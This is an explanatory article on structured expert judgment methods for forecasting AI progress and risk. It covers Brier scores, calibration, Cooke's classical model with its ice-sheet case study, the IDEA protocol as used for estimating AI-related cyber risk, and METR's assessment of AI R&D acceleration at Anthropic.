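# Structured expert judgment in AI forecasting

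## What structured expert judgment is and how forecasts are scored

Structured expert judgment is a family of methods for getting numerical estimates from experts about quantities nobody can yet measure. An organiser writes precise questions, asks several experts for probabilities or ranges and their reasons, combines the answers by a disclosed rule, and keeps the individual answers on file. Drawing out the experts' beliefs is called elicitation, and combining them, for instance by taking the mean or median, is called aggregation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treats the two together as "formalized methods for extracting and aggregating expert judgments".

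The informal alternative to structured expert judgment is to ask a well-known professor or convene a committee. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a textbook chapter on conservation decisions, reports that seniority and credentials are poor guides to accuracy. In an open discussion, the first people to speak can sway the group because some listeners start to doubt their own views and others keep quiet to protect their reputations. The chapter recommends asking several people, following a protocol, and asking only about facts, since answers about what to do also depend on values.

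### Origins

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer, who published an account of it in 1963, had experts answer separately, gave them information between rounds and asked again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) summarizes the method as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. At the CIA, Sherman Kent worked on the wording of intelligence reports. According to Hickman's *How Not To Predict The Future*, Kent asked 23 NATO analysts to turn phrases from such reports into percentages, and "probable" meant 30% to one analyst and 80% to another. Kent wanted the agencies to use a short list of phrases with fixed odds, but they largely ignored his advice.

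Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on risk analysis at Delft, later proposed weighting experts by their answers to test questions. Philip Tetlock, a political scientist, held his first forecasting tournament in 1984 and spent two decades collecting numerical predictions from experts and informed laypeople. The experts did badly, though Hickman points out that this early work never compared them with superforecasters. Tetlock identified superforecasters later, as the people with the top records in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. One superforecaster, Marc Koehler, had worked on China for years as a US diplomat. He finished in the top 2% overall but did poorly on the China questions.

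### Why AI forecasting leans on experts

Weather forecasters are strikingly accurate, partly because they can check their forecasts against the weather every day. Nobody can yet do this for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not arrived. (Language models wrote most of the text of this RAND report, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Nobody has a track record on catastrophes caused by AI either, and neither kind of event has a past frequency on which to base a forecast.

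Where measurements do exist, they quickly become outdated. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when the language model GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%. Sarma and colleagues write that later models then bunched in the high 80s, which made the test little use for telling them apart. A newer measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The nonprofit evaluator METR keeps a running list of time horizons in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and in May 2026 it added a warning that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Six months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds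 that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Experts fill the gap, but few people know both how developers build AI and how, say, a biological attack works. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* suggested practised forecasters as a partial substitute, though some doubted that they could handle very technical questions.

### One sentence taken apart

In November 2026, METR published the results of an investigation inside the AI company Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says, roughly, that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as a year ago and that much of the reason is AI itself. That summary contains three kinds of claim.

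The observed facts are the scores of Anthropic's released and unreleased models on particular tests, and the computing power used to train them. Two people with the same access would record the same figures.

The "twice as fast" figure comes from a statistical model, since nobody can observe a rate of progress directly. Anthropic condenses many test scores into one index, and the report compares the index's growth before and after October 2025. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a ratio of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The interval accounts for noise in the data, but not for the possibility that the index is the wrong measure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR gives two reasons it might be: easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually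 slow.

The rest is the expert judgment of METR's staff, who thought the true figure was around two but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, a wider range than the statistics alone gave them. They also attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with much uncertainty. METR labeled such statements subjective conclusions and listed its empirical findings separately. A headline can easily omit that distinction, along with the details that METR's estimate covered only "well-specified tasks" and that its baseline was the period from March 2024 to October 2025, not simply the year before.

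Numerical estimates can also be judgments. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR gave these estimates very little weight because respondents had put little effort into their answers and because a speedup for one person does not mean an equal speedup for the company.

Time horizons also combine measurement with expert judgment. METR records whether a model succeeds at each task, fits a curve to the results and reads the horizon off the curve. When it has no reliable human completion time for a task, it may use an expert's estimate of how long a person would need. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with more uncertainty about the human times. The trend was more robust than the horizons themselves. The doubling time changed by less than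 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### Disagreement and conflicts of interest

The record of a forecast also needs to include any disagreement between experts who answered the same question, and any conflict of interest, meaning a financial, professional or institutional stake that could sway an answer. Keeping track of both is called conflict awareness.

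If ten experts each put an event at 20%, their mean is 20%. The mean is the same if five say 2% and five say 38%, but then somebody is probably badly wrong, and a reader who sees only the mean won't know that the experts disagree. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. One person's estimate can also change with how the question is broken up. Hickman estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by multiplying six conditional probabilities (80%, 95%, 80%, 60%, 55% and 80%) and got 16.1%, but got 1.7% using a colleague's plausible way of breaking up the same question.

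It helps to know which layer a disagreement belongs to. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. This disagreement is mainly about how far one can extrapolate from the test results rather than about the results themselves, since METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. More data of the kind Naam uses could narrow it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how to put a disagreement on record. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

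Conflicts of interest can undermine averaging, which works because independent errors partly cancel. If most of a panel works for, or takes money from, the same industry, their errors may lean the same way, and averaging won't remove that shared bias. The best evidence that funding influences findings comes from other fields. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) cites an analysis of nutrition research in which fully industry-funded studies were seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies with no industry money. AI research is heavily exposed to such conflicts because, as *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) observes, the companies that regulation might restrain also control the data and pay for much of the research. Disclosure is also inconsistent, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that one article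 on AI policy had seventeen authors, five of whom had undisclosed industry affiliations.

The Anthropic investigation also involved possible conflicts of interest. METR takes no payment for such work but accepts access and tokens (free use of the models) from the companies it evaluates. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also had the right to redact, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed more than half of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. This doesn't show that the estimate is wrong or in which direction it might be biased, since rapid progress might please investors and alarm regulators. But outsiders have to take more on trust, and they know about the redactions only because METR disclosed them.

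### From a bare prediction to a forecast

A bare prediction is a claim that lacks a probability, a date or a test. For example, according to the summary of METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, AI agents "may match human researchers at challenging months-long research projects in under a decade" if recent trends hold. This claim has a rough date but no probability, because "may" is compatible with both 5% and 95%. It also has no test, because nobody has said which projects count or what matching means.

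An invented forecast on the same subject might give a 60% probability that, by 31 December 2030, an AI agent will equal or beat the median human team on at least five of ten named research projects, each of which took the human teams at least three months, with reviewers grading the results blind. Everything after the date is part of the resolution criteria, the rule that decides whether the event happened. Because the projects are named in advance, any dispute over the choice can take place before the outcome is known. The date lets the forecaster publicly revise the probability as evidence comes in.

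Experts have reasons to avoid giving numerical probabilities. At a panel in June, described by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock said that a phrase like "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%, and that high-status forecasters have little to gain from giving a number and risk losing standing if they are wrong. Vague wording also lets experts' motives influence their forecasts. An expert who wants more caution can describe an unlikely event in words that suggest a higher probability, without saying anything false.

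### The Brier score

A forecast can be scored once it is known whether the event happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

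Hickman describes a question from September 2022, when the crowd on a forecasting platform gave a 94% chance that Xi Jinping would still lead the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. Hickman gave 72%, having added up too many unlikely ways for Xi to lose the post. Xi stayed, so the crowd's forecast scores 0.0036 and Hickman's 0.0784.

Why square the difference? Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *p* but may state any number *q*. With probability *p* the event happens and the score is (1 − *q*)²; otherwise it is *q*². The expected score is therefore

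*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

which multiplies out to *p* − 2*pq* + *q*², or, in a more useful arrangement,

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The second term does not depend on what the forecaster states. The first is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 from saying so, 0.25 from saying 90%, and 0.30 from saying 100%. If the penalty were the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from an honest 70% and only 0.30 from saying 100%, so forecasters would have an incentive to exaggerate.

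Honest forecasting is the best strategy only for people who want to maximize their expected score. In a contest that rewards only the winner, a wild guess can be worthwhile. Scores are comparable only on the same questions, because the term *p*(1 − *p*) is large for a toss-up and tiny for a near-certainty.

### Calibration

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because unlikely events sometimes happen. With many forecasts, one can check calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. The record below is invented.

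| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% |

This forecaster is well calibrated except in the last row, where events given a 90% chance happened only 70% of the time. The overconfidence adds (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04 to the average Brier score for that row, which is 0.25 when forecasts of 70% would have scored 0.21.

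Besides being calibrated, a good forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones, an ability Tetlock calls resolution (unrelated to resolution criteria). If 50 of 100 events happen, a forecaster who says 50% for every event is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts are useless and get a Brier score of 0.25. Another forecaster says 90% for half of the events, of which 45 happen, and 10% for the other half, of which 5 happen. This forecaster is just as well calibrated and gets a better score of 0.09.

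In AI forecasting, only questions with near dates build up a record like the one in the table. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone may be well calibrated on next year's test scores but badly calibrated on the arrival of AGI. A good short-term record is some reason to listen to a forecaster, and probably a better one than a job title, but it cannot show whether they are well calibrated on long-term questions.

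The same check works for ranges. If an expert gives 90% intervals for many quantities, about nine in ten of those intervals should contain the true value. According to *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, people's 90% intervals typically contain it half the time or less.

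## Cooke's classical model: weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Most people give ranges that are too narrow, but some do much better than others. Roger Cooke's classical model, which dates from the 1980s, is a method for identifying the better ones with test questions. Each expert answers the target questions, which are the ones of real interest, and a set of seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more weight in the combined answer to the target questions, and those who do badly may get none.

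### The ice-sheet panel

Computer models of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets represent some important processes poorly, and satellites have observed the ice for only about 25 years. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) used the judgments of 22 experts to estimate how much the ice will add to sea level. Cooke was one of the paper's five authors.

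Thirteen of the experts met in Washington, DC, in January 2018 and nine near London a month later. The organisers picked researchers who had published actively over the previous five years or so, and tried not to take several from the same group. Nine other people declined, four because they could not attend and five because they did not want to.

At each two-day workshop, the experts discussed the wording of the target questions, then each spent six to eight hours answering in private. For every quantity they gave three values, which they thought the truth had a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. A typical target question was how many millimetres Greenland's meltwater runoff would add to sea level by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C. Others covered snowfall and the flow of ice into the sea, at two levels of warming and at dates up to 2300.

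Bamber and colleagues used 16 seed questions. As an example, they had sent the experts an earlier study's question about how much mass per square metre Iceland's nine main ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–2010. On the second day the organisers showed everyone the preliminary combined results and invited revisions, but few people changed anything.

### From ranges to weights

An expert's three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the lowest value, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above the highest. Let *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) be these expected shares, and let *s* be the shares that the expert actually got on *N* seed questions. The mismatch between them is

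*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

where the sum runs over the four bins and an empty bin adds nothing. *T* is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart.

The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least as large as *T* by chance. With enough independent questions, *T* for such an expert approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (four bins, minus one because the shares must add up to 1), so the score is the area of that distribution's tail beyond *T*. Cooke called the model "classical" because it treats each expert as a hypothesis to test, as in classical hypothesis testing.

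Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions, and one true value falls in the lowest bin, four in each middle bin and one in the highest. The shares are (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), so

*T* = 20 × (0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln 0.889) = 20 × (0.139 − 0.094) = 0.89

and the score is about 0.83. The table compares this expert with some other invented ones.

| Seed questions | True values in each bin | *T* | Calibration score |
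|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 10.6 | 0.014 |
| 16 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 16.3 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 4, 1, 1, 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

The expert in the last row is severely overconfident, with eight of ten true values outside the stated ranges. The experts in the third and fourth rows show ordinary overconfidence, with half the true values outside their 90% ranges. Of these two, the one who answered 16 questions gets a much lower score because bad luck is a less plausible explanation for missing half the values on a longer test.

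Calibration alone would favour people who give uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score that measures how concentrated an expert's answers are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval containing every expert's values and the true answer, then extends it by 10% at each end. The expert's score for the question is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*r*), where *r* is the share of that interval that each of the expert's bins takes up. The analyst then averages the scores over the questions. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

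An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. If the well-calibrated expert in the first row of the table has an information score of 0.55 and the overconfident one in the last row has 1.15, the products are 0.46 and 0.000006. The first expert then gets about 76,000 times as much weight, even without a cutoff. Precise answers can hardly ever make up for bad calibration. In the ice-sheet panel, calibration scores varied over seven orders of magnitude, while information scores varied by less than a factor of three.

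The model uses a cutoff because a theorem shows that, with some positive cutoff, experts maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they really believe. The theorem does not specify the cutoff's value, so analysts usually drop the worst-calibrated expert, then the next worst, and so on, and keep the group whose combined answer scores best on the seed questions.

### What the weighting changed

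One expert in each workshop had misunderstood a definition or a baseline, and the team left their answers out. Bamber and colleagues scored the other 20. Eight of them, six from Washington and two from London, had calibration scores above the chosen cutoff of 0.01. The other twelve got no weight at all. These are some of the scores:

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
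| No. 14 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 30% |
| No. 3 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 28% |
| No. 8 | 0.15 | 1.28 | 11% |
| No. 24 | 0.036 | 1.96 | 4% |
| No. 10 | 0.0039 | 1.96 | 0 |
| No. 1 | 0.000007 | 2.44 | 0 |
| All 20, equally weighted | 0.13 | 0.55 | – |

Expert 3 gave the least informative answers to the seed questions but still received over a quarter of the weight, while expert 1 gave the most informative answers and received none. The equally weighted combination was better calibrated than 17 of the 20 individual experts. Averaging the answers of overconfident experts who disagree produces wide ranges, which contain more of the true values.

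The usual way of choosing a cutoff would have kept only experts 3 and 14, both from the Washington workshop. The team chose 0.01 so that the result would include experts from both workshops. With 5°C of warming, the published median for the ice's contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 is 51 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. With 2°C, the median is 26 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm.

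Among the eight experts who passed, the weights made little difference. The median for 2100 with 5°C of warming was 43 cm with performance weights and 46 cm with equal weights, and the upper ends of the 90% ranges were 170 and 179 cm. These figures exclude the roughly 8 cm that the team later added for the melting rate of 2000–2010. Leaving experts out mattered much more. In a simpler calculation that treated the ice processes as independent, all 20 experts with equal weights gave a median of 81 cm, and experts 3 and 14 alone gave 51 cm. For 2300, the medians were 414 and 250 cm. A test of 16 questions can therefore lower a projection by more than a metre, so it matters a great deal whether such tests pick out the right people.

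### Do the weights beat a plain average?

In an early comparison across 45 studies, performance weights beat equal weights 44 times. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison measured success by Cooke's own combined score, on the same seed questions that had set the weights.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the weights on questions that had not been used to set them. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, but a result at least that good would occur by chance about one time in five. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of these results and confirmed them, but thought the test was biased against performance weights. Removing a question raises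 the weights of experts who got it badly wrong and lowers the weights of those who got it right, so the prediction of its answer relies too much on the wrong experts.

Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 studies into halves and used each half to set weights that he tested on the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke puts the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is 0.0047, which is still small. However, the two comparisons from each study share the same experts, so they are not really independent.

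Clemen also asked whether the weights reward honesty on each separate question. They reward it in the long run over the whole set of answers, but may not on a single question. For example, an expert might be sure that all ten true values will fall inside the stated ranges, five above the middle values and five below. Honest answers would get a calibration score of 0.55, but the expert could raise it to 0.68 by deliberately placing one range so high that the true value falls below it.

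The Brier score does not have this flaw, but Cooke did not use it because it can favor a badly calibrated forecaster over a perfectly calibrated one. For example, two forecasters might give the chance of rain on 1,000 days, each using 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.17. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. These probabilities are badly calibrated, yet they get a Brier score of 0.08, and lower is better. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would be right to prefer the second forecaster, but Cooke wants probabilities that a risk analyst can take at face value.

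Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) ran a much larger test in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, covering 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. For each study, they set the weights on 80% of the seed questions, scored the combined answers on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by chance about twice in ten million tries. The combined score was 1.63 times as high on average.

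The gain came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted answers were a good deal more informative than the equally weighted ones but somewhat worse calibrated, with average calibration scores of 0.43 against 0.54. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use, and a planner who mainly fears an unexpected extreme might reasonably keep the wider, equally weighted ranges.

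Cooke and colleagues also compared single best estimates. Averaging the experts' medians gave typical errors 1.65 times as large as taking the median of the performance-weighted combination. But combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights achieved most of that improvement, and performance weights reduced the error by only about another 12%.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts are real or just noise. For each study, they shuffled the answers to every question among the panel members 1,000 times. If no expert were really better than another, about two or three of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration score in the top 5% of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. So some experts really are better than others, at least on seed questions, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that noise may explain all the differences in about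 a fifth of the panels.

Picking out the best experts reliably is harder. When Cooke and colleagues split the 16 ice-sheet questions in all 560 possible ways, eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of those eight had all the weight on some splits and none on others. They conclude that the evidence supports the method but not any particular set of weights. The cutoff of 0.01 seems steadier. When Bamber and colleagues dropped one seed question at a time, the combined answer changed far less than the experts differed from one another.

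Cooke invented the method, has a professional stake in it, and is an author of most of the evidence in its favour, though he has put the data online for anyone to reanalyse. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, Lin and Cheng (2009) ran their own comparison by leaving out one question at a time, and found that performance weights and equal weights both did significantly better than relying on the single best expert.

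### Keeping the disagreement

According to *Cooke's procedure for expert judgement*, a set of notes from Mark Burgman's 2005 book on environmental risk, the classical model starts from the assumption that expert judgments naturally and legitimately differ. The model does not seek consensus, and the procedure includes a step for identifying the questions on which the experts differ most.

Cooke's way of combining answers also preserves disagreement. Suppose two experts have equal weight, and one gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 while the other gives 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a range neither expert believes. Cooke instead averages the probability distributions, so half the combined weight is near each expert's answer and the combined range is about 0 to 11.

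In the ice-sheet study, the experts also wrote down their reasons. Asked why West Antarctica had been losing ice in recent decades, seven experts mainly blamed natural variability, seven mainly blamed outside causes such as warming, and eight gave the two equal weight. Bamber and colleagues published this split, which no single number could convey. They also named the participants and released their individual answers, though the table of scores identifies experts only by number. Twelve experts received zero weight, so their answers did not count toward the combined result, and readers can find their views only in the raw answers.

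### Seed questions about AI

Examples of the method being used on AI are hard to find. The OECD considered it for a project in which computer scientists judged whether AI could pass tests written for people. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who describe the choice, acknowledge that performance weights account for differences in expertise, but note that valid weights are hard to obtain and that scoring experts may alienate them. The OECD also wanted a consensus if possible, since what current AI can do ought to be knowable. It chose a modified Delphi process instead, with a survey and an online discussion.

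Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, applied a method related to Cooke's, with language models as the experts. They used a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds and weighted seven models by the probabilities each gave to the right answers, not by the chi-square score. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, the weighted panel got 87.8% right, compared with 83.8% for an equal average. The best single model got 88.0%, so the weights mostly helped by limiting the influence of weaker models, although the weighted panel made fewer confident mistakes than the best model. The seed and target questions came from the same tests, an advantage that human experts forecasting the future of AI would not have.

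*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used past changes in food prices for its seed questions and future changes for its target questions. Seed questions for those AI experts could ask about test scores, such as the time horizon METR will report for the best model it evaluates next quarter. Getting enough questions should be easy. Clemen thinks the method probably needs more than ten, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), and AI developers publish far more results than that.

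Keeping the answers secret is harder. People who follow AI closely already know the best-known past scores, so the questions would have to be about results that are obscure, unpublished or not yet produced. Employees of AI companies may have seen the unpublished results. They would then get high weights for having access rather than good judgment, and they also have the clearest conflicts of interest. This is a serious problem in a panel where two people can end up with more than half the weight.

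AI test scores also tend to move together, because one strong new model can raise dozens of them at once. An expert who failed to foresee that model would misjudge all of those scores, and the chi-square calculation would count that one mistake as dozens of separate errors. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated related seed questions and found that a test that should wrongly reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies on conflict and economics, 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Calleo offers corrections, but adding more questions of the same kind helps only up to a point.

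The largest difficulty is how much the seed questions differ from the targets. Next quarter's scores depend mostly on models that companies are already training, while the arrival of AGI may depend on discoveries, chip supplies and laws that do not exist yet. Ice-sheet researchers face a milder version, since the physics of melting will be the same in 2300. Splitting the seed questions only tests whether skill carries over from some of them to others, not to the targets. Cooke and colleagues note that if experts differ because of something peculiar to the seed questions, the results may not extend to the targets. (The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a later case, offers some direct evidence on whether near-term accuracy is related to long-range views.) Some important targets also do not fit the format. An expert can give 5%, 50% and 95% values for the year AGI arrives, but not for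 whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

Seed questions could still help catch overconfidence. If an expert's ranges for next quarter's scores are far too narrow, there is good reason to distrust equally narrow ranges for 2040, even though a good result would have proved little about long-range skill. A panel on AI could therefore use a low cutoff to remove the most overconfident members and weight everybody else equally. In the ice-sheet study, equal weights for the eight experts who passed would have moved the median for 2100 by only 3 cm.

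## Estimating cyber risk from AI with the IDEA protocol

Cooke's method needs seed questions, and good ones are hard to find for AI risks. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) can work without them. It grew out of biosecurity work for the Australian government, and *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2017) is a step-by-step manual for it.

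In December 2025, SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published two papers that use IDEA to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack. AI companies usually decide on safeguards by testing what a model can do, but these tests don't measure harm, so they can't show how much a safeguard reduces the risk. The SaferAI team wanted to estimate the damage in dollars per year.

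### Answering alone, talking, answering again

In the first step, the experts receive the same background material and each answers every question alone, giving a first estimate and a written reason for it. The organisers then look for the questions on which the experts differ most. At this stage they summarise the group's view with the median, so that one extreme answer doesn't distort it.

In the cyber study, superforecasters led the next step, an online discussion, and probed the experts' reasons. The experts then received a summary and answered every question again in private. The organisers combined these second answers mathematically.

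IDEA is a modified form of the Delphi method that does not require experts to agree. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* notes that a group does not need a consensus when its answers are combined mathematically. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) criticise the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the International Union for Conservation of Nature for telling expert groups to reach consensus with little advice on how to do it. The discussion in IDEA is meant to bring out new evidence and catch cases where two people have understood a question differently.

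Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of crown-of-thorns starfish at one reef and the number of stranded turtles. They randomly assigned 76 participants to eight groups, collected the answers remotely, and scored them once the measurements came in. A group's pooled answers were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and the second round improved both. This is decent evidence for the procedure on questions that monitoring programmes could settle fairly quickly, but most of the quantities in the cyber study will never be checked against measurements.

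### The four-part question

For each quantity, the experts answer four questions in this order:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible value?
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible value?
3. Realistically, what is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between your lowest and highest values?

The usual alternative is to ask for a 90% range directly, which invites the overconfidence described earlier. The four-part format helps in two ways. First, the expert considers low and high outcomes before settling on a best guess, so the best guess is less likely to act as an anchor that keeps the range narrow. Hemming and Burgman (2018) add in *Who to Trust?* that thinking about why a first belief might be wrong leads experts to information they had overlooked. Second, the expert doesn't have to construct a range to fit a percentage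 someone else chose. It is probably easier to look at a finished range and feel about 70% sure of it, and an expert whose range is too narrow for 90% can give a lower confidence in the fourth answer.

The drawback is that one expert's range may be a 60% range and another's a 95% range, so the analyst has to convert them to a common level before comparing them. A simple way is to stretch or shrink each side of the range in proportion. If *C* is the expert's stated confidence and *S* is the common level, then

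new lowest = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × *S*/*C*

new highest = best guess + (highest − best guess) × *S*/*C*

*Assessing the Risk of a Canine Rabies Incursion in Northern Australia* used this kind of conversion to put experts' ranges for quantities such as the number of dogs per boat on a common 80% confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess for a probability is 40%, with a lowest value of 25% and a highest of 70%, and the expert is 60% confident in that range. At the 80% level, the lowest value becomes 40 − 15 × 80/60 = 20%, and the highest becomes 40 + 30 × 80/60 = 80%.

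This is only a rule of thumb. If the expert's beliefs followed a bell curve, moving from 60% to 80% confidence should widen the range by about half, but the formula widens it by a third. It can also produce impossible values. If an expert gives a best guess of 80% and a highest value of 97%, with 60% confidence, the formula raises the highest value to almost 103%. The SaferAI team avoided this by fitting a curve to each expert's answers, using the stated confidence as an input. For probabilities they used beta distributions, which cannot go below 0 or above 1.

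### What the benchmark shows and what the expert adds

Estimating next year's damage from AI-assisted attacks requires guessing both how capable AI will be and what attackers will achieve with it. SaferAI's design separates these two guesses.

The risk model's input is a score on one of two public benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. The team picked five tasks from each benchmark, ranging from easy to hard. Whether an AI solves a task is observed directly, and the team chose benchmarks that don't rely on another language model for marking.

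The expert judges only what a score implies. They estimate the value of a given factor, assuming that a particular task is the hardest one an AI can solve and that attackers have full access to that AI. Solving a task means succeeding at it more than nine times out of ten. Such an AI would also manage the easier tasks but would mostly fail at harder ones. Murray and colleagues encouraged the experts to consider what else an AI at that level could probably do, since attackers rarely need to solve competition puzzles.

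Because the question is conditional, the expert doesn't have to forecast when such an AI will exist. When a new AI appears, an analyst can enter its score and get a new risk estimate from the old judgments. The paper's figures for the best available AI already need this update, because they date from October 2025, when the top BountyBench score the team used was 12.5%.

The factual side still involves some judgment. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the team had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, merged the rankings and asked an expert to check a sample. Real AI systems fail some easy tasks and solve some hard ones, so converting a score into "the hardest task it can solve" takes some approximation. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although several of the nine kinds of attack depend on it.

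The team drew the baselines, which describe attacks without useful help from AI, from incident reports and industry statistics, then had an expert review each set. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, the team gave one expert twelve probabilities, three of which it had falsified. The expert objected to all three, and the team concluded that the process works.

However, this was a weak test because the team had warned the expert that some values might be false, and two of the objections were mild. The team had raised the estimate for one step from 50% to 85%. The expert called this probably a little high and suggested 60%, and a reviewer who had not been warned might have accepted the 85%.

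### From one probability to a yearly loss

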